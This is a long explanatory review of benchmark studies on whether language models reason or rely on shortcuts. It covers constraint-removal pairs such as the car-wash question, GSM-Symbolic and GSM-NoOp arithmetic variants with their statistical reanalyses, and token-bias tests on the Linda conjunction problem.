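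Stating the obstacle raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on Active questions from 0.80 to 0.97, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.87 to 0.98. The irrelevant clause changed no model's accuracy by more than about 0.02. These models could evidently use the constraint once it was stated, so their errors probably came from failing to infer it or to give it enough weight. But CORE-100 has no Removed version with a comparable added clause, so we can't tell from the Explicit version whether any mention of a difficulty pushes a model towards C.

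### The human reference

The raters' selectivity of 0.867 is higher than that of every model except DeepSeek V4 Pro. Li and colleagues call this reference optimistic, because the same ratings decided which scenarios to keep. A scenario was kept only if at most one of the five raters dissented on each version, so the raters' p_A had to be at least 0.8 and their p_R at most 0.2, which makes S at least 0.6. A fairer comparison would need new raters. The confidence intervals for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 include 0.867, so the evidence that these three are less selective than people is weak.

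By the formula above, the raters themselves have a gap of about 0.03, so the Removed questions were slightly less clear-cut for people too. They also rated the Removed texts less natural, at 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 in the three rounds, compared with 4.0 to 4.2 for the Active texts. DeepSeek R1's gap of 0.043 is not much larger than the raters', so its excess of over-activation may be partly due to the questions. GPT-5.4's gap of 0.111 is more than three times the raters' gap, so it is harder to explain this way.

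The two errors arguably don't matter equally. A person who drives to buy a gift card still gets the gift card, but a person who walks to the car wash can't wash the car. A cautious model could therefore give better advice overall than its selectivity suggests. This is a fair objection to using S to measure usefulness, but a weaker one if the aim is to find out whether a model's answers depend on the constraint.

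### Varying the distance

A pair of questions shows whether removing the constraint changes the answer, but not how the constraint weighs against the cue. To study this, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash for seven open-weight models, whose developers have published their parameters. Anyone can run such a model and read off the probability it gives to each possible next word. They added "Final:" after the question and calculated

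s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE).

The model favours walking when s is positive and driving when s is negative. Each one-unit increase in s multiplies the odds of "walk" by about 2.7.

They measured s at 14 distances d from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. If the constraint governs the decision, the car wash curve should be flat and below zero, because the car has to be there at any distance. If the constraint is only one input among others, the car wash curve should have the same shape as the coffee shop curve but lie lower:

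s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ,

where δ is a negative number that represents the effect of the constraint.

None of the seven curves was flat. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash, so it still favoured walking to the car wash by more than 100 to 1. Both scores fell as the distance grew, and the model first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. Needing the car shifted its answer towards driving, much as a longer distance did.

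The two curves had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.97 and an average shift δ of −2.0 to −10.1. A high correlation is weak evidence that the shapes match, because any two curves that fall steadily will correlate strongly. The shift is also less constant than the formula implies. For Qwen3-8B, the curves are 8.8 apart at 10 metres but 4.9 apart on average. For six of the models, though, the conclusion doesn't depend on the curves' exact shape. These models favoured walking to a nearby car wash and driving to a distant one, so distance decided an answer it should not have affected.

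The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues argue that it was right only because it had little preference for walking in the first place. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was just 0.9, so a modest shift of −2.5 was enough to keep the car wash curve below zero. The slope of that curve doesn't prove their point, since a model that fully applied the constraint might still become more confident in "drive" as the distance grew, because a longer distance is another reason to drive.

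Other tests support them. GPT-OSS-120B chose C in only 48% of its answers to the Active presence questions in CORE-100, and Wunderlich reports that it answered the original car wash question correctly in one run out of ten. However, the distance sweep used a different method, in which the model had to answer without first writing a chain of thought, so its score there may not predict how it would answer in normal use.

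Li and colleagues found similar curves for trips to fill the tank at a petrol station and to replace a flat tyre. The tyre scenario is less convincing, because they count "drive" as correct there, while HOB lists driving on a flat tyre as an example of a failed precondition. When they varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service, or how far someone would have to carry a heavy purchase, the two curves again rose and fell together, but the shift was large enough that most of the models chose the right option at every value. A constraint can therefore be one input among others and still nearly always determine the choice.

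They also replaced single phrases in the car wash question to compare the influence of the distance with that of the goal. For Qwen3-8B, changing the distance had 38 times the effect of changing the goal when the new phrase contradicted the old one, but only 8 times the effect when it was vaguer. The contradicting distance was 100 kilometres, and the vaguer one was "not far". Because the ratio depends so much on the replacement, Li and colleagues treat it as only a rough indication.

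### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

Several groups have looked for instructions that make models answer the car wash question correctly. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* reports that a template for structured reasoning, used on its own, led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer "drive" in all 100 runs. Every response also mentioned that the car must be at the car wash, which is better evidence than the answer alone. But the constraint applied in every run, so the result can't show whether the template would also lead the model to infer constraints that don't exist.

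A prompt can have this effect. Li and colleagues told DeepSeek R1 to imagine, before answering, that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable, and to check whether its answer would still achieve the goal. Its over-activation rose from about 12% to about 43%, and its selectivity fell by 0.31. A test with only Active questions would have missed these changes, because accuracy on those questions fell by only 0.003.

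The preregistered comparisons tested three milder instructions, each on four models. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and to break the goal down into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically significant gain in selectivity, an increase of 0.04 when DeepSeek R1 was told to break down the goal.

These results are less encouraging than those from HOB. There, instructing GPT-5.4 to list the conditions raised the share of prompts it answered correctly in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, the same instruction lowered its selectivity by 0.04. Paired scoring alone can't explain the difference, because GPT-5.4 also improved on HOB's constraint-removed prompts, from 58.9% to 70.9%. HOB used looser pairs, free-form answers and a language model as grader, and any of these may have contributed.

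Llama 4 Scout is a clearer example of a misleading total. The instruction raised its overall HOB score by 6.6 percentage points, but its score on the constraint-active prompts fell by 9.9 points. The whole gain came from other prompts, mainly those with the constraint removed.

### Grading the paired answers

HOB used Qwen3-32B to grade its free-form answers and gave it a description of the constraint with each one. To see how such a description can affect grading, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of CORE-100 answers. They already knew which were correct, because a simple program could read the chosen option. For the Removed questions, the description still included the constraint from the Active version. Of 120 answers to those questions, 96 were correct, but GPT-5.4 marked 95 of the 96 wrong.

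With neutral grading instructions, the same grader agreed with the program on all 120 answers to the Removed questions. It also agreed on all 360 answers to the other three versions under both sets of instructions, so checking only those versions would not have revealed the problem. HOB's grader received a note that the constraint had been removed, so its scores shouldn't contain this many errors. It still agreed with two human annotators less often on the Removed prompts (87% and 75%) than on the others (89% to 97%).

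Graders can also make the opposite mistake. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), the experimenters deliberately replaced the reference answer given to graders with a different one. The graders often ignored it and relied on what they had learned in training. We therefore can't assume that a grader will use the information it receives, or that it will detect errors in it.

### Limits

Li and colleagues note several limits in their work. The correct answers in CORE-100 are everyday preferences that raters agreed on, and no expert checked the items on medicine, law or finance. The same volunteers served in all three rounds, so some rated revised versions of scenarios they had already seen. Claude helped draft the texts, which might have favoured the two Claude models, although they came only fourth and sixth on the balanced score.

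Making the model choose between two options also makes answers easy to score, but it leaves out the hedged advice a model might give in conversation. Li and colleagues tried only one wording of each instruction. They didn't test whether letting a model reason for longer would make it more selective, which is a large gap for reasoning models because longer reasoning might give them more chance to notice the constraint or to invent one.

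They also limit their claims to behaviour. When they describe a model as right for the wrong reason, they mean only that it answers the Active question correctly but gives the same answer when the constraint is removed.

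## Changing numbers and adding irrelevant sentences in arithmetic word problems

Li and colleagues had to ask people for the right answer to each version of a scenario in CORE-100. With arithmetic word problems, a computer can change the numbers and calculate the new answer. A model that uses general reasoning should do about as well with the new numbers as with the old ones, and adding an irrelevant sentence shouldn't change its answer. A model that has memorised the original problem may fail when the numbers change. One that picks its operations from single words, such as "smaller" or "discount", may fail when the added sentence contains such a word.

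Most of these experiments start from GSM8K, a collection of over 8,000 grade-school problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It has been public since 2021, so models may have seen its test questions and answers during training.

### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of GSM8K's test questions into templates. One question describes 62 toys, of which 31 are building blocks, 8 are stuffed animals, 9 are stacking rings and the rest are bouncy balls. It asks for the number of balls, which is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. The templates replace names and numbers with variables, each with a list or range of permitted values, and add conditions that keep the answer sensible, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. A computer filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 questions. These form 50 tests,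 each with one variant of all 100 original questions.

Mirzadeh and colleagues gave these tests to 25 models. Each prompt began with eight worked examples and told the model to think step by step. Scores varied from test to test, and Gemma2-9B's 50 scores spanned more than 12 percentage points. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original 100 questions than they typically did on the variants. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers did.

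The researchers also varied the difficulty of the problems. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs less per minute after the first ten minutes. An easier version leaves out the price change, a harder one adds a second price change, and the hardest also adds a discount on large bills. From the easiest level to the hardest, the instruction-tuned chat model Gemma2-9B-it scored 84%, 79%, 68% and 42%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored between 93% and 95% at every level.

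Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models had seen the original questions in training. They also concluded more broadly that language models match a problem to similar ones from their training and imitate the steps, rather than reasoning logically. Two later analyses question whether the scores support the broader conclusion.

### How much variation to expect

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, point out that scores would vary even if a model's strategy never changed, because it would still make occasional slips in arithmetic. Suppose a model has probability p of answering any question correctly, and its answers are independent. On N questions, the number of correct answers then has a standard deviation of

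√(N × p × (1 − p)).

For Gemma2-9B, with p = 0.79 and N = 100, the expected standard deviation is about 4.1 percentage points. Fifty tests with that spread would typically have a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst scores, which is more than the gap of about 12 that Mirzadeh and colleagues found noteworthy. The standard deviation they measured was lower, at 3.0, probably because some templates are easy for the model and others are hard, so its results on many of them hardly vary.

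The same formula explains why scores became more variable as the problems became harder. The product p × (1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so the spread grows as accuracy falls from 90% towards 50%. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the growing spread as a sign that pattern matching was becoming more difficult. The fall in accuracy is also ambiguous, because an extra clause usually adds a calculation, and with it another chance of error.

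Ivanova and colleagues then tested whether each model's scores on the originals and the variants differed by more than chance would explain. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants (Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and an early chat version of Mistral-7b), and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. Two of these four results may come from errors in the published table. On the variants, it lists the same score for Gemma-7b and its chat version (25.6%), although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals, and the same score for Llama3-8b and its chat version (74.6%). *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the experiment and found that Gemma-7b scored 48% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants, and that Llama3-8b did worse on the variants.

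The lack of a significant drop for the other 21 models is weak evidence that new numbers don't affect them. With only 100 original questions, a score of 85% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the test could easily miss a real drop of five points. Pooling the models gives more power, but related models tend to make the same mistakes and shouldn't count as separate evidence. Ivanova and colleagues therefore chose one model from each of seven families and compared the seven pairs of scores. The drop was just significant at the 5% level when they used the largest model in each family (p = 0.047), but not when they used the smallest (p = 0.078).

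In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under these assumptions, but reject the assumptions. They give the example of a pupil who can do all grade-school problems and no high-school ones. On a test with ten of each, the pupil always scores 50%, but describing this as a coin toss on every question would be misleading. Likewise, a model that understands a problem should still solve it when only the names change, which Gemma2-9B often failed to do.

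This point is reasonable for renamed problems, because new names don't make the arithmetic harder, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the original one. Gemma2-9B's answers depend on the names, which should be irrelevant, so its reasoning isn't perfectly reliable. The model could still be using a mostly sound procedure that sometimes fails, or it could be matching problems to remembered examples, and the renamed problems don't show which.

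### A baseline for each question

The example of the pupil also suggests a better analysis, in which each question has its own level of difficulty. Długosz and colleagues used one, called a mixed model. (This is a statistical model, fitted separately to the answers of each language model.) In the notation of statistical software, its fuller version is

Correct ~ Variant + γ + (1|Id).

The sign ~ means "depends on". Correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Variant is 1 for a question with new names and numbers and 0 for an original. The term γ measures how large the numbers in the question are. Id says which of the 100 templates the question belongs to, and (1|Id) gives each template its own baseline. Written out as an equation, this is

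log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × Variant + c × γ + u,

where p is the probability of a correct answer and p/(1 − p) is the odds. The baseline u is positive for a template that the language model finds easy and negative for one that it finds hard. The coefficient b is the main quantity of interest, because it measures how much a question's being a variant changes the odds when the template and the size of the numbers stay the same.

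The baselines are needed because variants of the same question aren't independent. If a language model gets the original and all 50 variants wrong because it misreads one phrase in the template, the mixed model can be used to attribute the errors to the template's difficulty instead of counting them as 51 separate failures.

The word "mixed" refers to the combination of fixed and random effects. The effects of Variant and γ are fixed, meaning they are the same for every template. The baselines are random effects, which the analysis treats as a sample from a wider population of possible templates. This is appropriate because Mirzadeh and colleagues wanted to draw conclusions about grade-school problems in general from the 100 they picked.

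Długosz and colleagues used bootstrapping to measure the uncertainty in their estimate of b. They drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and fitted the mixed model to all the questions from those templates. They did this 2,000 times for each language model. If nearly all the estimates of b are on the same side of zero, the effect probably doesn't depend on a few unusual templates.

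The first analysis left out γ and covered 20 of the original 25 models, all with published parameters. Eight showed a statistically significant drop in accuracy, and none showed a significant gain. Phi-2's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 39.7%. For a given template, its odds of answering a variant correctly were 0.23 times its odds on the original question, so a 50% chance of solving the original would mean about a 19% chance of solving a variant. The other seven models lost between 6.9 and 8.5 percentage points. After correction for the number of models tested, only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

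Even so, accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models, by 5.3 points on average across all 20. This is weaker evidence of a general effect than it would be if the models' results were independent, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happen to be easier than the variants, every model's score will tend to fall, whatever its strategy.

### Larger numbers

The variants contain larger numbers than the original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues intended to keep the numbers close to GSM8K's range, but their template about toys requires a total between 100 and 500, so it can't generate the original question, where the total was 62. Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the originals with those in the variants. At the cutoff where the two distributions differ most, the share of numbers below the cutoff is 12 percentage points higher in the originals.

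Ivanova and colleagues estimated how much the choice of numbers could matter by testing two models on simple additions. For the template about toys, they calculated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 86.6% of the time with numbers near the original ones and 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For the chat version of Llama3-8b, the difference was only 0.8 points, and both estimates cover only one template.

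Mirzadeh and colleagues had also checked the arithmetic. They extracted the equations that Gemma2-9B's chat version wrote in its solutions and found that 98.9% were correct for GSM8K and 98.3% for the variants. This small difference grows as errors accumulate over several steps. In a solution with four equations, the chance that all are correct would be 95.7% for GSM8K and 93.4% for the variants. Arithmetic could therefore account for about two points of this model's drop, which was 7.9 points in the original study and 3.4 in the repeat.

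The term γ in the mixed model separates the two effects more directly. γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in the question. A question that mentions 10 boxes and 100 pencils has γ = 1 + 2 = 3, and adding a zero to either number raises γ by one. Once Długosz and colleagues included γ, the effect of being a variant was no longer significant for four of the eight models. This is consistent with larger numbers having caused those drops, but a real effect can also lose its significance because adding a related variable usually makes an estimate less precise.

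They got stronger evidence by having the model write a short program, which a computer then ran, instead of solving the problem in words. The model still had to choose the right operations, but it no longer had to carry them out. Phi-2 scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants, so its large drop had disappeared. Its trouble with the variants was probably in the calculation, and it seems to have chosen the operations about as well with new numbers as with old ones.

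Two other models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, did worse on the variants only with the standard prompt. With that prompt, Gemma-2-9b scored 69.0% on the originals and 61.1% on the variants. When the worked examples listed the given quantities before the solution, it scored 72.0% and 71.2%. The size of the numbers didn't explain its drop with the standard prompt. Długosz and colleagues think these two models were reproducing patterns from training, which would be the closest match to the original claim, but they acknowledge that the models might just be sensitive to the format of the prompt.

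For most of the models, then, the drop in accuracy on problems with new numbers is too small and has too many possible causes to show which strategy they use. Długosz and colleagues tested only models with up to 27 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier, so their results may not apply to the strongest models of that time or to current ones.

### The kiwi problem

Irrelevant sentences had a much larger effect. In an early test of this kind, GSM-IC (2023), Shi and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to each of a set of GSM8K problems. According to *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025), models did much worse on the altered problems even when they had solved the originals. They improved when the prompt included worked examples with irrelevant sentences, or when the experimenters sampled several solutions and took the most common answer.

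Mirzadeh and colleagues used sentences that seem more relevant. They called their test GSM-NoOp, because the added statement calls for no operation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The question is how many kiwis he has. Small kiwis still count, so the answer is

44 + 58 + 88 = 190.

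OpenAI's o1-mini and the much smaller Llama3-8B both answered 185. Each wrote that Sunday's total was 88 − 5 = 83.

The answer 185 is a signature error, the specific wrong answer that a particular shortcut would produce. This shortcut turns every number in the text into an operation, chosen by nearby words such as "smaller". Accuracy could also fall for other reasons. The longer text might make it harder to keep track of the quantities, or the model might make an arithmetic mistake, but these errors would produce a variety of wrong totals. If an unrelated mistake were equally likely to give any of 20 wrong totals, including 185, the chance that three wrong answers in a row would all be 185 is 1 in 8,000.

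Two more examples from the study follow the same pattern. In one, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and some paper for $19, and the irrelevant detail is that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. The other asks how much more ten loaves at $9 each cost than ten muffins at $3 each, and mentions that the buyer plans to donate three loaves and two muffins. The correct answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini both left out the donated items and answered $39. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe these errors as typical, but they don't report what share of the wrong answers matched the ones the shortcut would produce. That share would have been better evidence for the shortcut than the overall scores.

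### Scores on GSM-NoOp

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the 25 models. The third column is for problems with an added clause that does affect the answer, like the second price change in the phone call problem.

| Model | New names and numbers | Relevant clause added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 63.4 | 18.0 |
| Llama3-8b (chat version) | 74.6 | 53.8 | 18.6 |
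| Gemma2-27b (chat version) | 88.3 | 80.7 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 93.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 94.3 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 95.4 | 77.4 |

Phi-3-mini had the largest drop on GSM-NoOp, scoring more than 65 points lower than on the full GSM8K test. Ivanova and colleagues doubted most of the other findings but confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp than on the original questions.

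The last two columns are more informative together than either is alone, much like the Active and Removed questions in CORE-100. A strategy that uses every clause gets the problems with a relevant clause right and those with an irrelevant clause wrong. A strategy that ignores the added clause does the reverse. GPT-4o lost only one point when the clause mattered and 32 points when it didn't, so most of its extra errors came from using information it should have ignored. (The clauses in the two columns are different, so these aren't minimal pairs.)

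Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed the eight worked examples in the prompt. In one condition, all eight were variants of the question the model had to answer, but they left out the irrelevant clause. The model could have solved the problem by repeating the same steps with new numbers. Most of the models tested this way still did about as badly as before, although a few that were weaker on the ordinary problems improved a lot. Ivanova and colleagues point out that this result is strange if the models are pattern matchers, because the prompt contained the right pattern eight times.

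In the other condition, the examples were eight different problems from GSM-NoOp, with solutions that ignored the irrelevant clause. Llama-3-8B's accuracy stayed the same and Phi-3's fell slightly, whereas such examples helped on GSM-IC. The clauses in GSM-NoOp look more relevant, which might explain the difference, but the two tests also used different models.

### Is the clause really irrelevant?

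People usually mention a fact for a reason, so if a problem says that five of the kiwis are small, a reader might suppose that the small ones don't count. On this view, answering 185 is a reasonable attempt to work out what the question means. The shortcut also leads to 185, so the answer alone doesn't show whether a model used the shortcut or read the question charitably.

The objection applies better to some examples than to others. In the problem about loaves and muffins, the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of them, so a reader has good reason to take the donation into account. In the problem about school supplies, the question is what Liam should pay now, and the current prices are given, so last year's prices seem irrelevant.

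An independent re-run in March 2026 tested the objection. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. On these questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed drops in accuracy similar to those in the original study. The experimenters then had GPT-5.5 classify each clause as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It judged only 117 of the 945 to be irrelevant. On those 117, accuracy was at most about two points lower than without the clause, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero.

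The experimenters concluded that the models had guessed sensibly at ambiguous questions. Some of the discarded clauses support this conclusion. In one, three of a basketball player's baskets later counted for two points instead of three, which would change his total. If many of the clauses in Apple's set were like this, the drop in accuracy of up to 65 points is weak evidence about the models' reasoning.

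However, the audit may have removed the questions the test needed. A model that tends to treat every number as relevant would also tend to classify misleading clauses as relevant or ambiguous. If GPT-5.5 shares this tendency with the models under test, its filter would keep mostly clauses that models easily ignore, and the drop would disappear whether or not the discarded questions were ambiguous. The filter also seems inconsistent. It kept a clause about unpaid days off in an earlier month but discarded one about last month's sale price, although both concern a period the question didn't cover.

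Claude Opus 4.6 audited the clauses too and kept 36% of them, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This sounds worse than it may be. Kappa is

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the share of items on which the judges agree and P_e is the share expected by chance. When one judge keeps three times as many items as the other, κ can't get close to 1. If the figure refers to the decision to keep or discard a clause, the highest possible value here is about 0.39, and a value of 0.32 means that Opus also kept nearly nine tenths of the clauses that GPT-5.5 kept. The two models mainly disagreed about how strict to be. The drops were also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set that Opus kept, which makes the result less dependent on one auditor. But both auditors are language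 models, so they may have the same blind spots.

The re-run also used a small sample of 117 questions. For a model that scores about 95%, the standard error is about two points, and somewhat more if several questions come from the same template. The re-run can therefore rule out a drop as large as the 32 points GPT-4o originally lost when irrelevant clauses were added, but not a drop of three or four points.

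The re-run gives good reason to doubt that the original drops measure only faulty reasoning, and it suggests that recent models are rarely misled by a plainly irrelevant clause. It doesn't establish that every earlier error came from a sensible reading of the question. The eight worked examples from GSM-NoOp showed that such clauses should be ignored, so a model that subtracted the small kiwis only because it assumed the clause was meant to matter would have stopped after seeing them. Llama-3-8B and Phi-3 didn't improve, although small models may also be bad at learning from such examples.

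Two further experiments would help distinguish between the explanations. One is to have people judge the clauses and solve the problems, as the volunteers did for CORE-100. The other, which Ivanova and colleagues suggest, is to tell the model that some of the information may be irrelevant. If the errors come from charitable reading, this warning should remove most of them. The warning might simply make the model ignore more of the text, so the experimenter would also need problems in which the extra clause matters.

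### Human selection and a matched filler

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, rebuilt GSM-NoOp with more human oversight. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and a person chose one that didn't affect the answer but was plausible enough to mislead. As a control, Qu and Gomes also wrote a filler version of each problem, with a neutral clause of the same length that contained the same numbers.

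Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024, solved 346 problems with the filler that it got wrong with the misleading clause. This figure leaves out any problems it solved with the misleading clause but not with the filler, so it isn't an estimate of the drop in accuracy. Neither the extra length nor the mere presence of an extra number can easily explain the 346 errors. In 720 of the model's wrong solutions to the problems with misleading clauses, the reasoning used a number that appeared only in the added clause. This count, of a kind the original study lacked, suggests that using the irrelevant number was a common error.

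These 720 solutions came from only 37 templates. The model evidently didn't turn every extra number into an operation, and the content of the clause mattered. This is consistent with some clauses being more ambiguous than others, but also with the model using a shortcut that only certain words trigger.

Qu and Gomes also examined the model's internal activity and concluded that the misleading clause interferes with its choice of operations, rather than with its reading of the story or its arithmetic. The answer 185 is consistent with this. The finding doesn't show whether the model used the shortcut or subtracted the small kiwis for a good reason, because it would have chosen subtraction in either case.

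### Distractors generated from a graph

Another way to avoid arguments about relevance is to generate the whole problem from a diagram of its quantities. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a test called GSM-DC this way in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* Each quantity is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second quantity depends on the first. The nodes needed for the answer form the solution path. A computer adds other nodes that the answer doesn't depend on, turns all the relationships into sentences and shuffles them.

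In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets. The Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The question is how many meat markets the Arts Campus has, so the solution is

3 → 3 + 1 = 4 → 4 × 4 = 16.

GSM-DC keeps the numbers small by using only the remainder after division by 5, which makes the final answer 1. The problem also gives the number of supermarkets on the Engineering Campus and a formula for the number of seafood supermarkets on the Arts Campus. These are distractors, because no arrow leads from either of them to the number of meat markets, so the answer doesn't depend on them. A model might still calculate them for completeness.

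Yang and colleagues wanted to vary what GSM-IC had kept fixed. GSM-IC added only one irrelevant sentence to each problem and used short solutions, whereas GSM-DC has up to 15 distractors and, in this experiment, solutions of two to five steps. They tested six models on 100 problems for each combination and scored each solution in three ways:

- Step accuracy requires every equation in the solution to be correct and to use only quantities that the solution has already defined.
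- Path accuracy requires the solution to include every necessary quantity and no unnecessary ones, even if the arithmetic is wrong.
- Answer accuracy requires only the correct final answer.

Path accuracy is the closest of these measures to counting signature errors, because it detects whether a distractor got into the solution, even when the final answer is right.

With five-step solutions, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Path accuracy fell similarly. Answer accuracy also fell, but less, and stayed relatively high. Each extra distractor also makes the problem longer, so varying the number of distractors doesn't separate the effect of irrelevant content from the effect of length, whereas Qu and Gomes's filler does.

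Yang and colleagues also report that distractors do more harm when the solution is longer. They describe the error rate E with m distractors by a power law,

E ∝ m^δ,

and estimate that δ rises from about 0.11 for two-step problems to about 0.49 for five-step ones for Grok-3-Beta. The second value is hard to reconcile with the step accuracies above. Grok-3-Beta's error rate rose from 57% to 81% as the number of distractors went from 1 to 15, which corresponds to a δ of only about 0.13. With δ = 0.49, the error rate would have nearly quadrupled, to more than 100%. The downward trend is clear from the scores, but the exponents are doubtful.

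Models can also learn to cope with distractors. After Yang and colleagues trained models on problems with many distractors, the models did better on new problems, including some unlike the training problems. As with BERT on HANS, the original failures seem to depend at least partly on the models' training data.

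## Giving a familiar problem a new story or new rules

The arithmetic tests changed the details of a problem but kept a familiar kind of story and the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Experimenters can also move a problem further from anything a model is likely to have seen in training. They can keep the logic and change the story, in which case a model using general reasoning should give the same answer as before. They can also change one of the rules, which usually changes the correct answer but not the method for finding it.

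### The Linda problem

In a famous experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked people to pick the likelier of two options:

- (a) Linda works as a bank teller.
- (b) Linda works as a bank teller and also takes part in the feminist movement.

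People tend to choose (b), which fits the description better. But (b) can't be more probable, because every bank teller who is active in the feminist movement is also a bank teller. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Judging the combination to be more probable is called the conjunction fallacy.

A language model may have learned the answer to a familiar problem along with the question, so *A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested models on new problems with the same logic. The paper defines a model as having token bias if systematically changing some tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes), without changing the logic, shifts its answers in a predictable direction.

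One of their examples is about Kai, a community leader who is passionate about his cultural heritage. Option (a) is that Kai works in law enforcement. In the original version, option (b) adds that he takes part in cultural preservation organisations. In the edited version, it adds that he learns to play the ukulele. A model that applies the conjunction rule chooses (a) in both versions. A model that picks the option that best fits the description chooses (b) in the original and probably (a) in the edited version. Only the original distinguishes these two strategies, so a high score on the edited version alone would be weak evidence that a model applies the conjunction rule.

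### Testing matched pairs

Jiang and colleagues gave each model both versions of every problem and looked at the pairs in which it got exactly one version right. Let n₁₂ be the number of pairs in which it got only the original right, and n₂₁ the number in which it got only the edited version right. If the edit makes no difference, these pairs should split about evenly, like heads and tails. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

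z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / √(n₂₁ + n₁₂).

If the edit had no effect, a value above about 2 or below about -2 would be unusual. Because the researchers ran many tests, they applied a correction that limits the share of false positives among the significant results.

In the main experiment, the edit replaced a fitting detail in the longer option with an irrelevant one. Across 400 pairs of problems, GPT-4 Turbo got only the original right in 7 pairs and only the edited version right in 357, so z = 350/√364 = 18.3. In the other 36 pairs it got both right or both wrong, so it solved at most 43 of the originals (11%) and at least 357 of the edited problems (89%). Choosing by fit would produce very close to these results.

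The effect depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt began with three worked examples, the counts were 1 and 38 for GPT-4 Turbo, and 0 and 1 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's counts were so low because it now solved nearly every problem in both versions. Jiang and colleagues argue that its failures with other prompts are enough to conclude that such models are not yet genuine reasoners. That conclusion seems too strong, since people also commit the fallacy, and many can apply the rule once reminded of it.

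But GPT-4o's success with examples is also ambiguous. The shorter option is always correct in these problems, so a model could get a perfect score just by choosing it. Replacing "and" with "or" would distinguish this shortcut from general reasoning. Linda is at least as likely to be "a bank teller or active in the feminist movement" as to be a bank teller, so the longer option would then be correct.

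### Was it Linda's name?

Another experiment put one solved example before each of 500 new problems. The example was either the original Linda problem or a version about a man called Bob. GPT-4 Turbo solved 110 problems after the Linda example but not the Bob example, and 13 after the Bob example but not the Linda example. For Llama-3-70B, the counts were 253 and 18. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the name "Linda", which often appears next to the correct answer in training data.

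However, the two examples differ in more than the name. Bob is an environmentalist who may work for a renewable energy company, which fits his description, whereas Linda's possible job as a bank teller doesn't fit hers. The correct option also comes first in the Linda example and second in the Bob example. It comes first in four of the five kinds of problem in this experiment, as Jiang and colleagues describe them, so a model that copied the position of the correct option from the example would do well after Linda and badly after Bob. The experimenters would have to change only the name to show that it matters.

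The other edits had mixed effects. For the celebrity test, Jiang and colleagues replaced a famous name in the problem, such as Taylor Swift, with an ordinary one. Their table shows a significant effect in only 19 of 54 combinations of model and prompt, although they write that the results were significant throughout.

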